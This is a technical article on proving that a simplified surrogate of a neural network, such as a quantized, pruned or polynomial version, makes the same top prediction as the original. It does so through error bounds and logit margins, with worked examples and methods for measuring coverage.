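# Certifying a neural network's predictions from a simplified surrogate: error bounds and logit margins

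## Surrogates, logit margins and the test that links them

People often replace a trained neural network (the true network) with a simpler function, called a surrogate. They may store the weights in fewer bits (quantization), delete some of the weights (pruning), drop the small terms of a matrix (truncation), or fit a polynomial to part of the computation. The surrogate's outputs rarely match the true network's exactly. For many purposes, though, only the final answer matters, and a small error in the scores behind it may leave it unchanged. We can prove that the answer is unchanged if a simple condition holds. The proof uses a limit on the surrogate's error and the gap between the surrogate's two highest scores.

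Those scores are the logits. A classifier outputs one per class, and a language model outputs one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The models examined in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had vocabularies of about 32,000 to 152,000 tokens. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. This keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and softmax isn't needed to find the top answer. The position of the largest logit is called the argmax. A language model that always outputs its argmax token is doing greedy decoding.

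The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. With a margin of 1.4, the leading class is about four times (e^1.4) as probable as the runner-up.

Much of the interest in proving that a surrogate matches the original network, rather than just running both and comparing them, comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out. A researcher who succeeds ends up with a simplified version of the network, and conclusions about the simplified version hold for the original only to the extent that the two behave alike. For example, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to output the largest of four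 whole numbers between 0 and 63. From the weights, they found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number's position in the list hardly seemed to matter, so they deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position. Average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

With that part gone, each network has become a surrogate for its former self. The accuracy figure is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the two versions agree on any particular list, since an answer gained on one list can offset an answer lost on another. Here one could check by running both versions on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million of them. That isn't possible for every prompt a language model might receive, so a proved error bound has to replace the exhaustive check. *BlockCert* (2025) is one attempt to make this routine. It replaces each block of a transformer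 with a structured surrogate and attaches a machine-checkable record of the approximation error. When it is applied to the language model TinyLlama, the per-block errors are measured rather than proved, which suggests how hard proved bounds are to obtain.

### The 2ε test

Write f(x) for the true network's logits on an input x and g(x) for the surrogate's. Suppose someone has proved that, for every x in some set of inputs and for every class k,

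|fₖ(x) − gₖ(x)| ≤ ε.

The number ε is the error bound and the set of inputs is its domain. The test is then:

*If x is in the domain and the surrogate's margin at x is greater than 2ε, the true network and the surrogate have the same top class at x.*

For the proof, let i be the surrogate's top class and j any other class. Then

1. fᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) − ε, because the error bound holds for class i;
2. fⱼ(x) ≤ gⱼ(x) + ε, because it holds for class j;
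3. fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x) − 2ε > 0, by subtracting the second line from the first and using the margin.

Class i therefore has the largest logit in the true network as well. The third line also shows that the true network's margin is at least the surrogate's margin minus 2ε. The argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture, its training or how the surrogate was obtained, which matter only for finding ε.

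This reasoning is old and elementary, and it appears under several names. In robustness verification, which aims to show that small changes to an input cannot change its label, one computes a guaranteed interval for each logit and checks that the lower end of the top class's interval is above the upper end of every other class's interval. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalizes neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, describes a margin condition of this kind as standard. The 2ε test is the special case in which every interval is gₖ(x) ± ε.

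The proof is symmetric in f and g, so the true network's margin can also be used to draw a conclusion about the surrogate. Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) use the inequality this way in *When Bits Break Recourse*. They study algorithmic recourse, which is advice to someone an automated system has turned down about the smallest change that would reverse the decision. An institution may compute that advice on the full-precision network and then deploy a quantized one, on which the advice may no longer work. Yahyati and colleagues prove that if quantization moves no logit by more than ε near the recommended point, and the full-precision margin in favour of the desired outcome exceeds 2ε there, the quantized network also gives the desired outcome.

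*RebaseKV* (2026) uses the same condition for language models. Its system lets an agent start writing from an out-of-date cache of intermediate results while the exact computation catches up. If the largest logit error at each step is below half the margin of the up-to-date computation, every drafted token matches the one the exact computation would have produced. The condition must hold at every step because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *RebaseKV* presents the check as requiring no extra computation, since the system already computes the exact logits at every drafted position. But with both sets of logits available, one could compare the two tokens directly. The inequality is more useful when ε comes from a proof made in advance and covers inputs on which nobody has run the true network.

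### A worked example, and why the factor is two

Suppose a surrogate with three classes outputs logits (4.1, 2.7, 0.3) on some input. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 79%, 19% and 2%. The margin is 4.1 − 2.7 = 1.4, so the test certifies the input for any ε below 0.7.

| Error bound ε | Lowest possible true logit, class 1 | Highest possible true logit, class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
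| 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Certified |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | Not certified: a tie is possible |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | Not certified: class 2 could win |

The test does not use the 79% figure. A surrogate that gives its top class a very high probability can still fail if ε is large, and one with a modest lead can pass if ε is small enough.

The table's rows also show why the factor of 2 cannot be reduced. For any surrogate logits, a true network could have a top logit that is lower by ε and a runner-up that is higher by ε. This network satisfies the error bound, and its lead for the original winner is the surrogate's margin minus 2ε. If the margin is less than 2ε, that lead is negative and the prediction changes. The surrogate's logits and a single ε are therefore not enough to certify an input whose margin is less than 2ε.

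With more information one can do better. Du and colleagues give the exact condition for a change of prediction: some rival must gain more on the leader than the original gap between them. In symbols, with i again the surrogate's top class, the prediction changes exactly when some class j satisfies

(fⱼ(x) − gⱼ(x)) − (fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)) > gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x),

provided neither network has a tie at the top. The left side can reach 2ε only when the two errors are as large as the bound allows and point in opposite directions. In their language models, Du and colleagues observe, the largest logit errors rarely fall on the top two candidates, which makes the 2ε test safe but pessimistic. A bound on the error in the difference between two logits removes some of that pessimism.

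The constant in a published result of this kind is worth checking before it is used in a certificate. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, used surrogates to explain why large networks do well on data they were not trained on. They call a classifier compressible if a simpler one matches every logit to within γ on the training set, which is the same set-up as above. Their main theorem pairs this error with a margin of γ, but guaranteeing the same prediction in the worst case takes a margin of 2γ. For example, logits of (1.5, 0) with errors of up to 1 can become (0.5, 1), which changes the prediction even though the margin was 1.5 times the error. The factor of 2 hardly matters for a theory of generalization, but a certificate that required only a margin of γ could cover predictions on which the surrogate and the network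 differ.

Ties need a little care too. When the margin equals 2ε exactly, the true network's top two logits may be equal, and then the answer depends on the software's tie-breaking rule, for instance "take the lowest index". That is why the test demands a margin strictly greater than 2ε. (One can move the strictness to the other side, as *RebaseKV* does, by requiring an error strictly below half the margin.)

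Exact ties between logits are rare with real numbers but common in 16-bit arithmetic. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama on 100 grade-school maths problems in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which divide their bits differently between range and precision. The outputs diverged on 59 problems. On 30 of those, the top two logits in BF16 were exactly equal at the step where the outputs first differed. A margin of zero fails the test for every ε, and in these cases it should, because only a tie-breaking convention decided the token.

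### An uncertified input is undecided

Failing the test shows only that the error bound is too weak to rule out a different answer. The two networks may still agree. In the example with ε = 0.8, the true logits might be (3.9, 2.6, 0.5), in which case the original network picks the same class as the surrogate, by a margin of 1.3.

The bound is still useful on such an input. Class 3 cannot win, because its true logit is at most 1.1 and class 1 has at least 3.3, so the winner must be class 1 or class 2. If it is class 2, it wins by at most 3.5 − 3.3 = 0.2. *D-JEPA* (2026), a paper on learned world models that pick the action with the lowest predicted cost, proves more generally that if every predicted cost is within η of the real one, the chosen action costs at most 2η more than the best available. How useful this is depends on the application. A planner loses little by taking an action that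 is nearly as good as the best, but a surrogate language model that outputs "no" where the original would have output "yes" has changed the answer, however close the scores were.

In their recourse experiments, Yahyati and colleagues estimated the logit error at each recommended point for networks trained on three standard datasets: census incomes, German credit applications, and COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records used to study predictions of reoffending. They compared two quantization methods on each dataset. No advice failed after quantization where the margin condition held. Between 36% and 43% of the uncertified advice, for which the condition did not hold, failed, depending on the dataset and method.

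The absence of disagreements among certified points is less impressive than it looks, because the algebra guarantees it when the error is measured at the point being certified. The algebra does not determine how many uncertified points disagree, and roughly three in five of them kept the same prediction. Reporting the uncertified share as a disagreement rate would therefore overstate the disagreement more than twofold.

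### Agreement, correctness and explanation

A certificate from the 2ε test proves that two networks give the same top answer. It does not prove that the answer is correct, though readers may easily assume it does because compressed networks are usually judged by their accuracy.

Equal accuracy is poor evidence of agreement. Du and colleagues ran the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 maths problems in both BF16 and FP16. It got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so the choice of format changed whether the answer was correct on 19 problems. Certified agreement also does not guarantee correct answers. The model got 63 problems wrong in both formats. If the two runs had produced the same tokens on those problems, with margins wide enough to certify every step, the certificates would have been valid even though the answers were wrong.

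Turning a proof of agreement into a proof of correctness requires knowing the right answers. If an input passes the test and the surrogate's answer is right, the true network's answer is also right, so the share of inputs that meet both conditions is a lower bound on the true network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues prove accuracy bounds directly, which is possible because their task, finding the largest of four numbers, has a well-defined right answer. Most tasks that people give to language models have no such definition, but an agreement certificate does not need one.

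A surrogate can agree with the network everywhere without explaining how the network reaches its answers. For example, a table of the network's answers for every possible input would agree perfectly but explain nothing about how the network computes them. Less extreme cases are a current problem in interpretability. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that several different circuits may implement the same input-output behaviour, so a simplified circuit that preserves the behaviour may not be the one the network uses. The simplified circuit may also preserve the measured behaviour but change others.

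There is some reason to think that good guarantees and good explanations tend to go together, but only when the guarantee takes little computation. Gross and colleagues compared many ways of proving a lower bound on the accuracy of their small transformers. The tightest bound came from brute force, which tries every input and reaches the full 0.9992 with about 2^47 arithmetic operations, but requires no understanding of the network. A proof that used part of the mechanism reached 0.953 with about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer. Even shorter proofs, at around 2^21 operations, reached about 0.70 when they used the mechanism in more detail, and half that when they left out one step of the reasoning. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) builds on this work and proposes using such proofs to score explanations, on the grounds that a faithful account of a mechanism should permit a short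 proof of a tight bound.

By the same reasoning, a small ε for a surrogate much simpler than the original is evidence for the surrogate as an explanation. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the experiments behind it concern networks with a single attention head. To claim that the surrogate shows how the true network computes its answer, a researcher has to look inside the true network, for example by altering the relevant components and checking that the output changes as predicted.

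### Every input in the domain, and how many of them qualify

For every input in the domain, including rare and adversarially chosen ones, a margin above 2ε guarantees that the surrogate and the network make the same prediction. But coverage, the share of inputs with a margin above 2ε, is defined only for a specified distribution of inputs.

With the networks and ε held fixed, coverage can be high on one distribution and low on another. Recourse, which advises people on how to get a decision reversed, is an example. On the census data, the best of the ordinary quantization methods that Yahyati and colleagues tried left accuracy at 0.857, against 0.858 for the full-precision network, but 12.1% of the advice computed on the full-precision network stopped working. The advice aims for the smallest change that reverses a decision, so the recommended points tend to lie just past the decision boundary,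 where margins are small. Coverage measured on ordinary applicants would therefore have been a poor guide to coverage on people who had followed the advice.

The domain matters as much as the distribution, because the implication is guaranteed only within the domain. In the robustness example of *TorchLean*, the domain is a box around one input, which contains infinitely many untested points. For Arora and colleagues, it is the training set. As they acknowledge, their theorem therefore bounds the error of the compressed network but not that of the original, unless the two can be shown to be close on all possible inputs.

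*T3C* (2026), a method for compressing networks at the time of use, bounds the change in logits for inputs in a calibration set, a sample set aside for tuning the compression. A new input is usually not in that set, so the bound gives no ε for it, even if it looks much like the calibration inputs. *T3C* also bounds the expected change in the logits, but an expectation cannot serve as ε either. An average error of 0.1 is compatible with an error of 5 on one input in a hundred, and the average does not identify that input.

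## Choosing an error bound to put into the test

The 2ε test is conservative because it uses one error bound for every class and every input in the domain. A more detailed bound can lower the threshold, sometimes enough that a test that certified nothing now certifies nearly everything. However, such a bound is harder to prove or requires more computation at each input.

The error on class k is eₖ(x) = fₖ(x) − gₖ(x). If i is the surrogate's top class, the true network's prediction can differ only if eⱼ(x) − eᵢ(x) is at least the surrogate's margin gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x) for some other class j. Each form of bound is a way to limit this difference in errors without running the true network.

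### The forms a bound can take

| Form | What someone has to prove | Gap required between leader i and every rival j | Numbers required for K classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Every error lies within ±ε | More than 2ε | 1 |
| Per class | The error on class k lies within ±εₖ | More than εᵢ + εⱼ | K |
| Pairwise | eⱼ − eᵢ lies within ±εᵢⱼ | More than εᵢⱼ | K(K − 1)/2 |
| One-sided | eⱼ − eᵢ is at most uᵢⱼ | More than uᵢⱼ | K(K − 1) |
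| Euclidean | The vector of all errors has length at most η | More than √2 η | 1 |

A per-class bound helps when the surrogate fits some classes much better than others, but it requires checking the leading class against every rival. For the earlier surrogate logits (4.1, 2.7, 0.3), suppose the errors are at most 0.3, 0.5 and 4.0. The leader is 1.4 ahead of the runner-up and needs a lead of only 0.8, the sum of their error bounds. It is 3.8 ahead of the third class but needs 4.3, so the input fails the test. Checking only the top two logits would have produced a false certificate. With a single ε, that check is enough because the threshold is the same for every rival and the runner-up is the closest one.

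A pairwise bound directly limits the difference between two errors. Ten classes have 45 pairs, but a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has about 11.6 billion. At any one input, only the pairs that include the leader matter, so a program can compute those K − 1 bounds on demand. Alternatively, a single bound R on the spread of the errors (the largest minus the smallest) covers every pair, and the test is then whether the margin exceeds R. The spread is never more than 2ε and can be far less.

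A pairwise bound of ±0.1 allows either the leader or the rival to gain up to 0.1 on the other, but only a gain by the rival can change the prediction. A one-sided bound uᵢⱼ limits only the rival's gain. If the simplification is known always to favour the rival, restoring the missing terms would widen the lead, so uᵢⱼ can be zero or even negative.

All of these numbers can also vary with the input, with ε(x) replacing ε. The surrogate may be very accurate on most of the domain and poor in a small region, and a constant ε applies the larger error from that region to every input. The test can use ε(x) only if it can be computed without running the true network.

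If every bound is as tight as possible, then uᵢⱼ ≤ εᵢⱼ ≤ εᵢ + εⱼ ≤ 2ε, so using a more detailed bound never reduces coverage. Provable bounds are looser in practice, and a crude proof may give a pairwise bound above 2ε. An input can safely be certified if it passes any one of several tests, because each test is a complete proof.

### A bound on the length of the error vector

Some methods, such as *T3C*, naturally limit the Euclidean length of the error vector, ‖e‖ = √(e₁² + … + e_K²), instead of its separate entries. *T3C* estimates how far compression moves the logits by adding up a contribution from each layer. Each contribution is calculated from the change in that layer's weights, the activations entering the layer, and a Lipschitz factor for the rest of the network (a limit on how much later layers can magnify a change). A proof along these lines would supply η. However, *T3C*'s own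 figure is not a proved bound, because the method estimates the Lipschitz factors by power iteration, which approaches a matrix's norm from below and can stop short of it.

Given only that ‖e‖ ≤ η, one could say that no single error exceeds η and use the 2ε test with a threshold of 2η. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that √2 η is enough. They study a single image classifier on an image and on a slightly altered copy of it, for instance one with a small rotation or some blur, and ask how far the logits must move before the label changes. The algebra is the same for two networks on one input:

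1. If the prediction changes, some rival j gains at least the surrogate's margin on i, so margin ≤ eⱼ − eᵢ ≤ |eᵢ| + |eⱼ|.
2. For any two numbers a and b, (|a| − |b|)² ≥ 0. Rearranging gives |a| + |b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²), which is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. Since eᵢ and eⱼ are two different entries of the error vector, √(eᵢ² + eⱼ²) ≤ ‖e‖.
4. Together these give margin ≤ √2 ‖e‖. A margin above √2 η therefore rules out a change.

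The factor of 2 is too cautious because two entries of a nonzero error vector cannot both be as large as the vector's length. Kalita and Singh point out that the factor √2 cannot be reduced. If the leader loses s, the rival gains s and no other logit moves, then the margin shrinks by 2s. The error vector has length √2 s, so the margin shrinks by exactly √2 times that length. With the earlier example's margin of 1.4, the √2 test tolerates an error vector of length up to about 0.99, while the factor of 2 allows only 0.7.

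The same inequality gives a certificate against changes to the input. If the logits are L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance r moves the logit vector by at most Lr, then a margin above √2 Lr guarantees that the label stays the same. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used the relation between Lipschitz constants and margins to put a lower limit on the size of any perturbation that could change a network's prediction. Kalita and Singh's inequality can also be used without a Lipschitz constant, but it then requires the actual movement of the logits, which is available only after processing the altered image. They instead use a threshold calibrated on other images, which gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof for each image.

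Whether the Euclidean test beats the 2ε test depends on how the errors are spread across classes. If one logit is wrong by 1 and the rest are exact, the Euclidean threshold is 1.41 and the 2ε threshold is 2. If all 32,000 logits of a language model are wrong by 1, the error vector has length √32,000 ≈ 179, so the Euclidean threshold rises to about 253, while the 2ε threshold is still 2. For large vocabularies, a bound on the error vector's length is useful only if the error is concentrated in a few tokens or mostly shared across tokens.

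### Errors that all the logits share

Suppose the surrogate leaves out something that adds 5 to every logit. Then ε is 5 and the 2ε test requires a margin above 10, although the surrogate's prediction is correct on every input. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which is largest or the softmax probabilities. For this reason, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which tracks how a language model's logits move from one step to the next, subtracts the average change from each entry before measuring the movement.

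The same subtraction improves a certificate. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the input but not on the class. If every eₖ(x) − c(x) lies within ±ε′, a margin above 2ε′ is enough, because c(x) cancels in eⱼ − eᵢ. Only the proof uses c(x), so running the test doesn't require knowing it. The Euclidean test can likewise replace ‖e‖ with the length of the error vector after subtracting its mean, which is never longer and is zero when the error is the same for every class. A pairwise bound needs no such subtraction, since it concerns only differences.

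Bounding the errors separately can also make the bound looser because the input that makes the error on class i largest may differ from the one that makes the error on class j largest, yet εᵢ + εⱼ combines the two. Gross and colleagues faced the same difficulty in proving accuracy bounds for their small transformers. They had to minimise a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying all combinations of x, y and z. Minimising the two parts separately is fast, but it lets y take one value in f and another in g. In an extreme case, f is k(y) and g is −k(y). The sum is always zero, but if k ranges from 0 to 10, the separate minima add up to −10.

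To fix this, they averaged g over z, which gives a part that depends only on y, and moved that part into f before minimising. The rest of g varies little, so treating it pessimistically weakens the bound only slightly. Omitting this step halved their accuracy bound.

### A two-class example

A small quadratic classifier shows how much the form of the bound can matter. Quadratic logits occur in practice in bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input and have no other activation function. Abohwo and Mosen (2025) explain in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* that each logit of such a layer can be written as x′Ax for a symmetric matrix A, and then as a sum Σ λₘ(vₘ·x)² over the eigenvalues λₘ and eigenvectors vₘ of A. In their digit classifiers, which use a modified version of this layer, the first few eigenvectors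 for each class matter much more than the rest, so dropping the small eigenvalues is an obvious way to make a surrogate.

Take two classes and a two-dimensional input x = (x₁, x₂), with true logits x′B₁x and x′B₂x, where B₁ = diag(1.0, 0.3) and B₂ = diag(0.6, 0.2). Written out, the true logits are

f₁ = x₁² + 0.3x₂² and f₂ = 0.6x₁² + 0.2x₂².

The surrogate keeps only the largest eigenvalue of each matrix, so g₁ = x₁² and g₂ = 0.6x₁². The errors are e₁ = 0.3x₂² and e₂ = 0.2x₂². The domain is the unit circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, with inputs spread evenly around it.

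The surrogate always puts class 1 first, or level, and its margin is 0.4x₁², which never exceeds 0.4. Each form of bound then gives a threshold:

| Bound | Threshold for the margin | Share of the circle certified |
|---|---|---|
| Single ε | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | None |
| Euclidean | √2 × 0.36 = 0.51 | None |
| Per class | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | None |
| Pairwise | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | Two thirds |
| One-sided | 0 | Everything except two points |

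The single-ε, Euclidean and per-class thresholds are all above 0.4, so no input can pass those tests. For the pairwise test, the difference between the errors is 0.1x₂², which is at most 0.1. An input passes if 0.4x₁² > 0.1, which means |x₁| > ½. These points lie within 60° of the horizontal axis on either side and cover 240° of the 360°.

Going from the surrogate to the true network never raises class 2's logit relative to class 1's, because e₂ − e₁ = −0.1x₂² is at most zero. Any positive surrogate margin is therefore enough for the one-sided test. The 2ε test certified nothing with this same surrogate, but the one-sided test certifies every input on the circle except (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the surrogate's logits are both zero. The true network gives class 1 the larger logit everywhere on the circle, by 0.4x₁² + 0.1x₂², so the two networks agree everywhere except possibly at those two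 ties.

Part of the gain in the table comes from knowing the sign of the errors. The dropped eigenvalues are positive here, so both errors are too. The true logit of class 1 is therefore at least g₁, and that of class 2 is at most g₂ + 0.2. Comparing these ranges certifies a prediction when the margin exceeds 0.2, which covers half the circle, and uses no information about how the two errors are related.

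Bounds that vary with the input also help. With ε(x) = 0.3x₂², the single-ε condition becomes 0.4x₁² > 0.6x₂², which holds on 44% of the circle. The pairwise condition becomes 0.4x₁² > 0.1x₂², which holds on 70%.

One-sided bounds don't always do this well. If we change the second matrix to diag(0.6, 0.4), the dropped terms raise class 2's logit by 0.1x₂² relative to class 1's. The one-sided threshold rises to 0.1, the same as the pairwise one, and both certify two thirds of the circle. The networks now disagree on about 30% of the circle, where 0.4x₁² < 0.1x₂² and the true network picks class 2. The pairwise bound that varies with the input certifies exactly the remaining 70%.

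### Computing bounds on differences

For any quadratic logits, let Rₖ be the part of class k's matrix that the surrogate drops. The rival's gain is then x′(Rⱼ − Rᵢ)x, and on inputs of length at most 1 it cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of Rⱼ − Rᵢ, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. One eigenvalue computation per pair therefore gives the best one-sided bound for both directions. In the example, R₂ − R₁ is diag(0, −0.1), whose largest eigenvalue is 0. Subtracting the matrices first matters, because computing the largest eigenvalue of each Rₖ separately and adding the results gives the per-class bound of 0.5 again.

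Gross and colleagues derived a cheaper method for errors that take the form of a row vector a times a matrix B, as happens when one replaces a matrix in the network with a low-rank approximation. For any two classes,

(aB)ⱼ − (aB)ᵢ = Σₖ aₖ(Bₖⱼ − Bₖᵢ) ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| × (largest minus smallest entry in row k of B).

The right-hand side bounds the spread R. Suppose one row of B is (5.0, 5.2, 4.9) and its coefficient is 1. Bounding each entry separately gives an ε of 5.2 and a threshold of 10.4, but this row adds only 0.3 to the spread. The calculation also avoids multiplying out the matrices. In a network of the size they studied (64 tokens, width 32), it takes about 4,000 multiplications and comparisons, while the full product takes 131,000 multiplications.

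The inequality is loose because it allows a different pair of classes in each row. This looseness accumulates when worst-case reasoning is applied to several matrices in succession. The product of matrices that determines attention in these transformers is very close to rank one, so a rank-one approximation of the whole product has a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error and proved nothing useful about accuracy.

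In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much bounding a difference directly can help in a related problem. An attention head gives each token in the text a score, and the token with the highest score receives the most attention. They wanted to prove that this top token stays the same when the numbers representing the input tokens all shift slightly. A token's score is q·kⱼ divided by a constant, where q is a query vector shared by all candidates and kⱼ is the token's key vector. The difference between two scores therefore depends on q·(kⱼ − kᵢ). Bounding the scores separately allows q to take a different value in each.

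Their theorem works with the difference. In the first layer of a network with no normalisation before attention, the difference is exactly a quadratic function of the perturbation, c + a·α + α′Hα, where each entry of α lies between −1 and 1. Replacing each term with its largest possible value gives the upper limit

c + Σ |aₖ| + Σ max(0, Hₖₖ) + 2 Σ |Hₖₗ|,

where the last sum runs over pairs k < l. If this limit is negative for every rival token, the top target cannot change. The argument doesn't need softmax, which preserves the order of the scores.

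Zhang and colleagues compared their method with CROWN, a widely used method that propagates linear upper and lower bounds through a network. They tested 160 cases at each of six perturbation sizes on a small transformer. At the smallest size, their method certified 95.0% of cases and CROWN certified 87.5%. The figures were 52.5% and 8.8% at a middle size, and 28.8% and 1.2% at the largest. Their method's advantage ranged from 7.5 to about 44 percentage points and averaged about 28. At all six sizes, the share of cases it certified equalled the share in which an intensive search found no perturbation that changed the target, so a better method could have certified few, if any, more cases.

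This result concerns perturbed inputs and attention targets, not the logits of a surrogate, so it gives no basis for expecting the same 28 points from an agreement certificate. The 28 points also don't all come from taking the difference. Zhang and colleagues also credit the exact treatment of the product of query and key and the test's omission of softmax, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

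Another of their results supports the rule of subtracting and adding before taking absolute values. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, CROWN certified 43.5% of first-layer attention targets at one perturbation size, while plain interval arithmetic, normally the cruder method, certified 52.3%. Their own method certified 70.2%. They attribute interval arithmetic's advantage over CROWN to summing over the 64 dimensions of each attention head before taking absolute values, which let positive and negative terms cancel. CROWN bounded each dimension separately and lost this cancellation.

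### Average error and the size of the domain

A surrogate with a small average error is much easier to find than one with a small proved bound. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial that approximates a network with one hidden layer with the smallest mean squared error, when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. The paper applies the method to a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) trained on MNIST handwritten digits. On a Gaussian mixture fitted to the digits, quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

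This is good evidence that the polynomials capture much of what the network does. Belrose and Rigg also found that patterns read off the linear approximation carry over to the network, since removing just four of them from the images cut its accuracy to below 50%. But the 95% is an average, so it provides no ε. The typical error is also larger than it sounds, since leaving 5% of the variance unexplained means a root-mean-square error of √0.05, or about 22%, of the outputs' standard deviation. An average can still support a statement about the share of inputs on which two networks agree, as in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026).

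On an unbounded domain, there is generally no finite ε that bounds the error between a ReLU network and a quadratic surrogate. Along any ray from the origin, the network's output eventually becomes linear. If the quadratic has nonzero curvature along that ray, it follows a parabola, so the gap between the two grows without limit.

Restricting the domain makes ε finite. The simplest case is a single ReLU, max(0, x), with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The least-squares quadratic is approximately 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x². It explains 96.7% of the variance and has a root-mean-square error of 0.11. Its largest error depends heavily on the domain:

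| Domain | Inputs outside the domain | Largest error, least-squares quadratic | Largest error, best quadratic for that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 to 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.27% | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.00006% | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| −10 to 10 | Practically none | 15 | 0.63 |
| All numbers | None | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The right-hand column gives the errors for a quadratic fitted to minimise the largest error instead of the average. For the domain from −r to r, the best choice is x/2 + x²/(2r) + r/16, and its largest error is r/16. On the domain from −10 to 10, this reduces ε from 15 to 0.63. The typical error rises from 0.11 to 0.36, because reducing the error at the extremes makes the fit less accurate near zero, where most inputs are. A polynomial chosen for its explained variance may therefore be a poor candidate for certification, so it helps to consider the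 certificate when fitting the surrogate.

Restricting the domain to the range from −2.5 to 2.5 leaves out about one input in eighty, and those inputs remain uncertified however large their margins are. The share left out may be much larger if the inputs in use differ from those used to choose the domain. Anyone using the certificate also has to check that each input is in the domain. This is easy for a box or a ball, but "images that look like digits" has no definition usable in a proof.

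Some domains are already bounded. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so every image lies in a box, but nearly all of that box is visual noise, and ε has to cover the noise too. In transformers, a step called LayerNorm rescales the activations. Zhang and colleagues prove that, before any learned scaling and shifting, no coordinate of its output can exceed √(d − 1) in size, where d is the width of the network. For GPT-2, which has a width of 768, the limit is about 27.7. This bounds the domain without any assumption about the data, but the domain is still far wider than the range on which a Gaussian fit is accurate. At an input of 27.7, the least-squares quadratic for a single ReLU is wrong by about 139.

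A bound that grows with the input can sometimes avoid the restriction. In the two-class example, the pairwise bound is 0.1 on the unit circle and 0.1r² on a disc of radius r. Using 0.1r² as a constant over the whole disc certifies only 39% of its area, because inputs near the centre have small margins but are held to a threshold set by the edge. Using 0.1‖x‖² instead certifies two thirds of the disc, whatever its radius, and two thirds of all directions in the unbounded plane. This works because the surrogate's margin grows at the same rate as its error. It does not help with a quadratic fitted to a ReLU network, because far from the origin nearly all of the quadratic's output is error, so the threshold grows as fast as the margin.

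## What fraction of inputs the test certifies in practice

An ε of 0.1 certifies almost every input if most of the surrogate's margins are above 1, and almost none if most are below 0.2. Estimating the fraction certified therefore requires checking the margins even after proving an ε. This takes little compute because the test needs only the surrogate's logits.

### Measuring coverage

One should choose the surrogate, the domain and the form of the bound, and prove ε, before looking at any test data. One then draws a fresh sample from the distribution of interest, runs the surrogate on every input, and counts the inputs that lie in the domain and have a margin above 2ε.

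Using the sample to choose the truncation biases the coverage figure. If someone tries twenty truncations and keeps the one that certifies the most sample inputs, coverage on new inputs will tend to be lower, because the choice was partly fitted to the sample. Each certificate is still valid, since a proved ε holds however the truncation was chosen. Taking ε from the largest error on the sample is worse, because that ε is no longer a proved bound.

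As an invented example, suppose ε is 0.4 and the surrogate's margin exceeds 0.8 on 1,740 of 2,000 images, so coverage on the sample is 87%. Each image either passes or fails, so the number that pass follows a binomial distribution. Wilson's formula, a standard interval for a proportion, gives 85.5% to 88.4% at 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same interval here but is unreliable near 100%. If all 2,000 images had passed, it would give an interval of zero width, while the exact calculation gives a lower bound of 99.85%.

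These intervals assume independent draws, but small margins cluster in hard passages. A sample of 100 documents with 1,000 tokens each therefore provides less information than 100,000 independent tokens would. Resampling whole documents gives a more accurate interval.

Sorting the margins gives the coverage for every ε, which one can plot as a curve. In the earlier two-class example on the circle, the surrogate's margin is 0.4x₁², and the share of inputs with a margin above t is (2/π) arccos √(t/0.4). Halving the pairwise threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise coverage from 67% to 77% of the circle. The slope of the curve shows how much coverage a tighter proof would add. If the logits are continuous, coverage is generally below 100% for any ε above zero, because the margin is zero wherever the surrogate switches from one class to another.

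Reading several values off one curve requires a wider margin of error than reading one value chosen in advance. With 2,000 images, the entire true curve lies within about 3 percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

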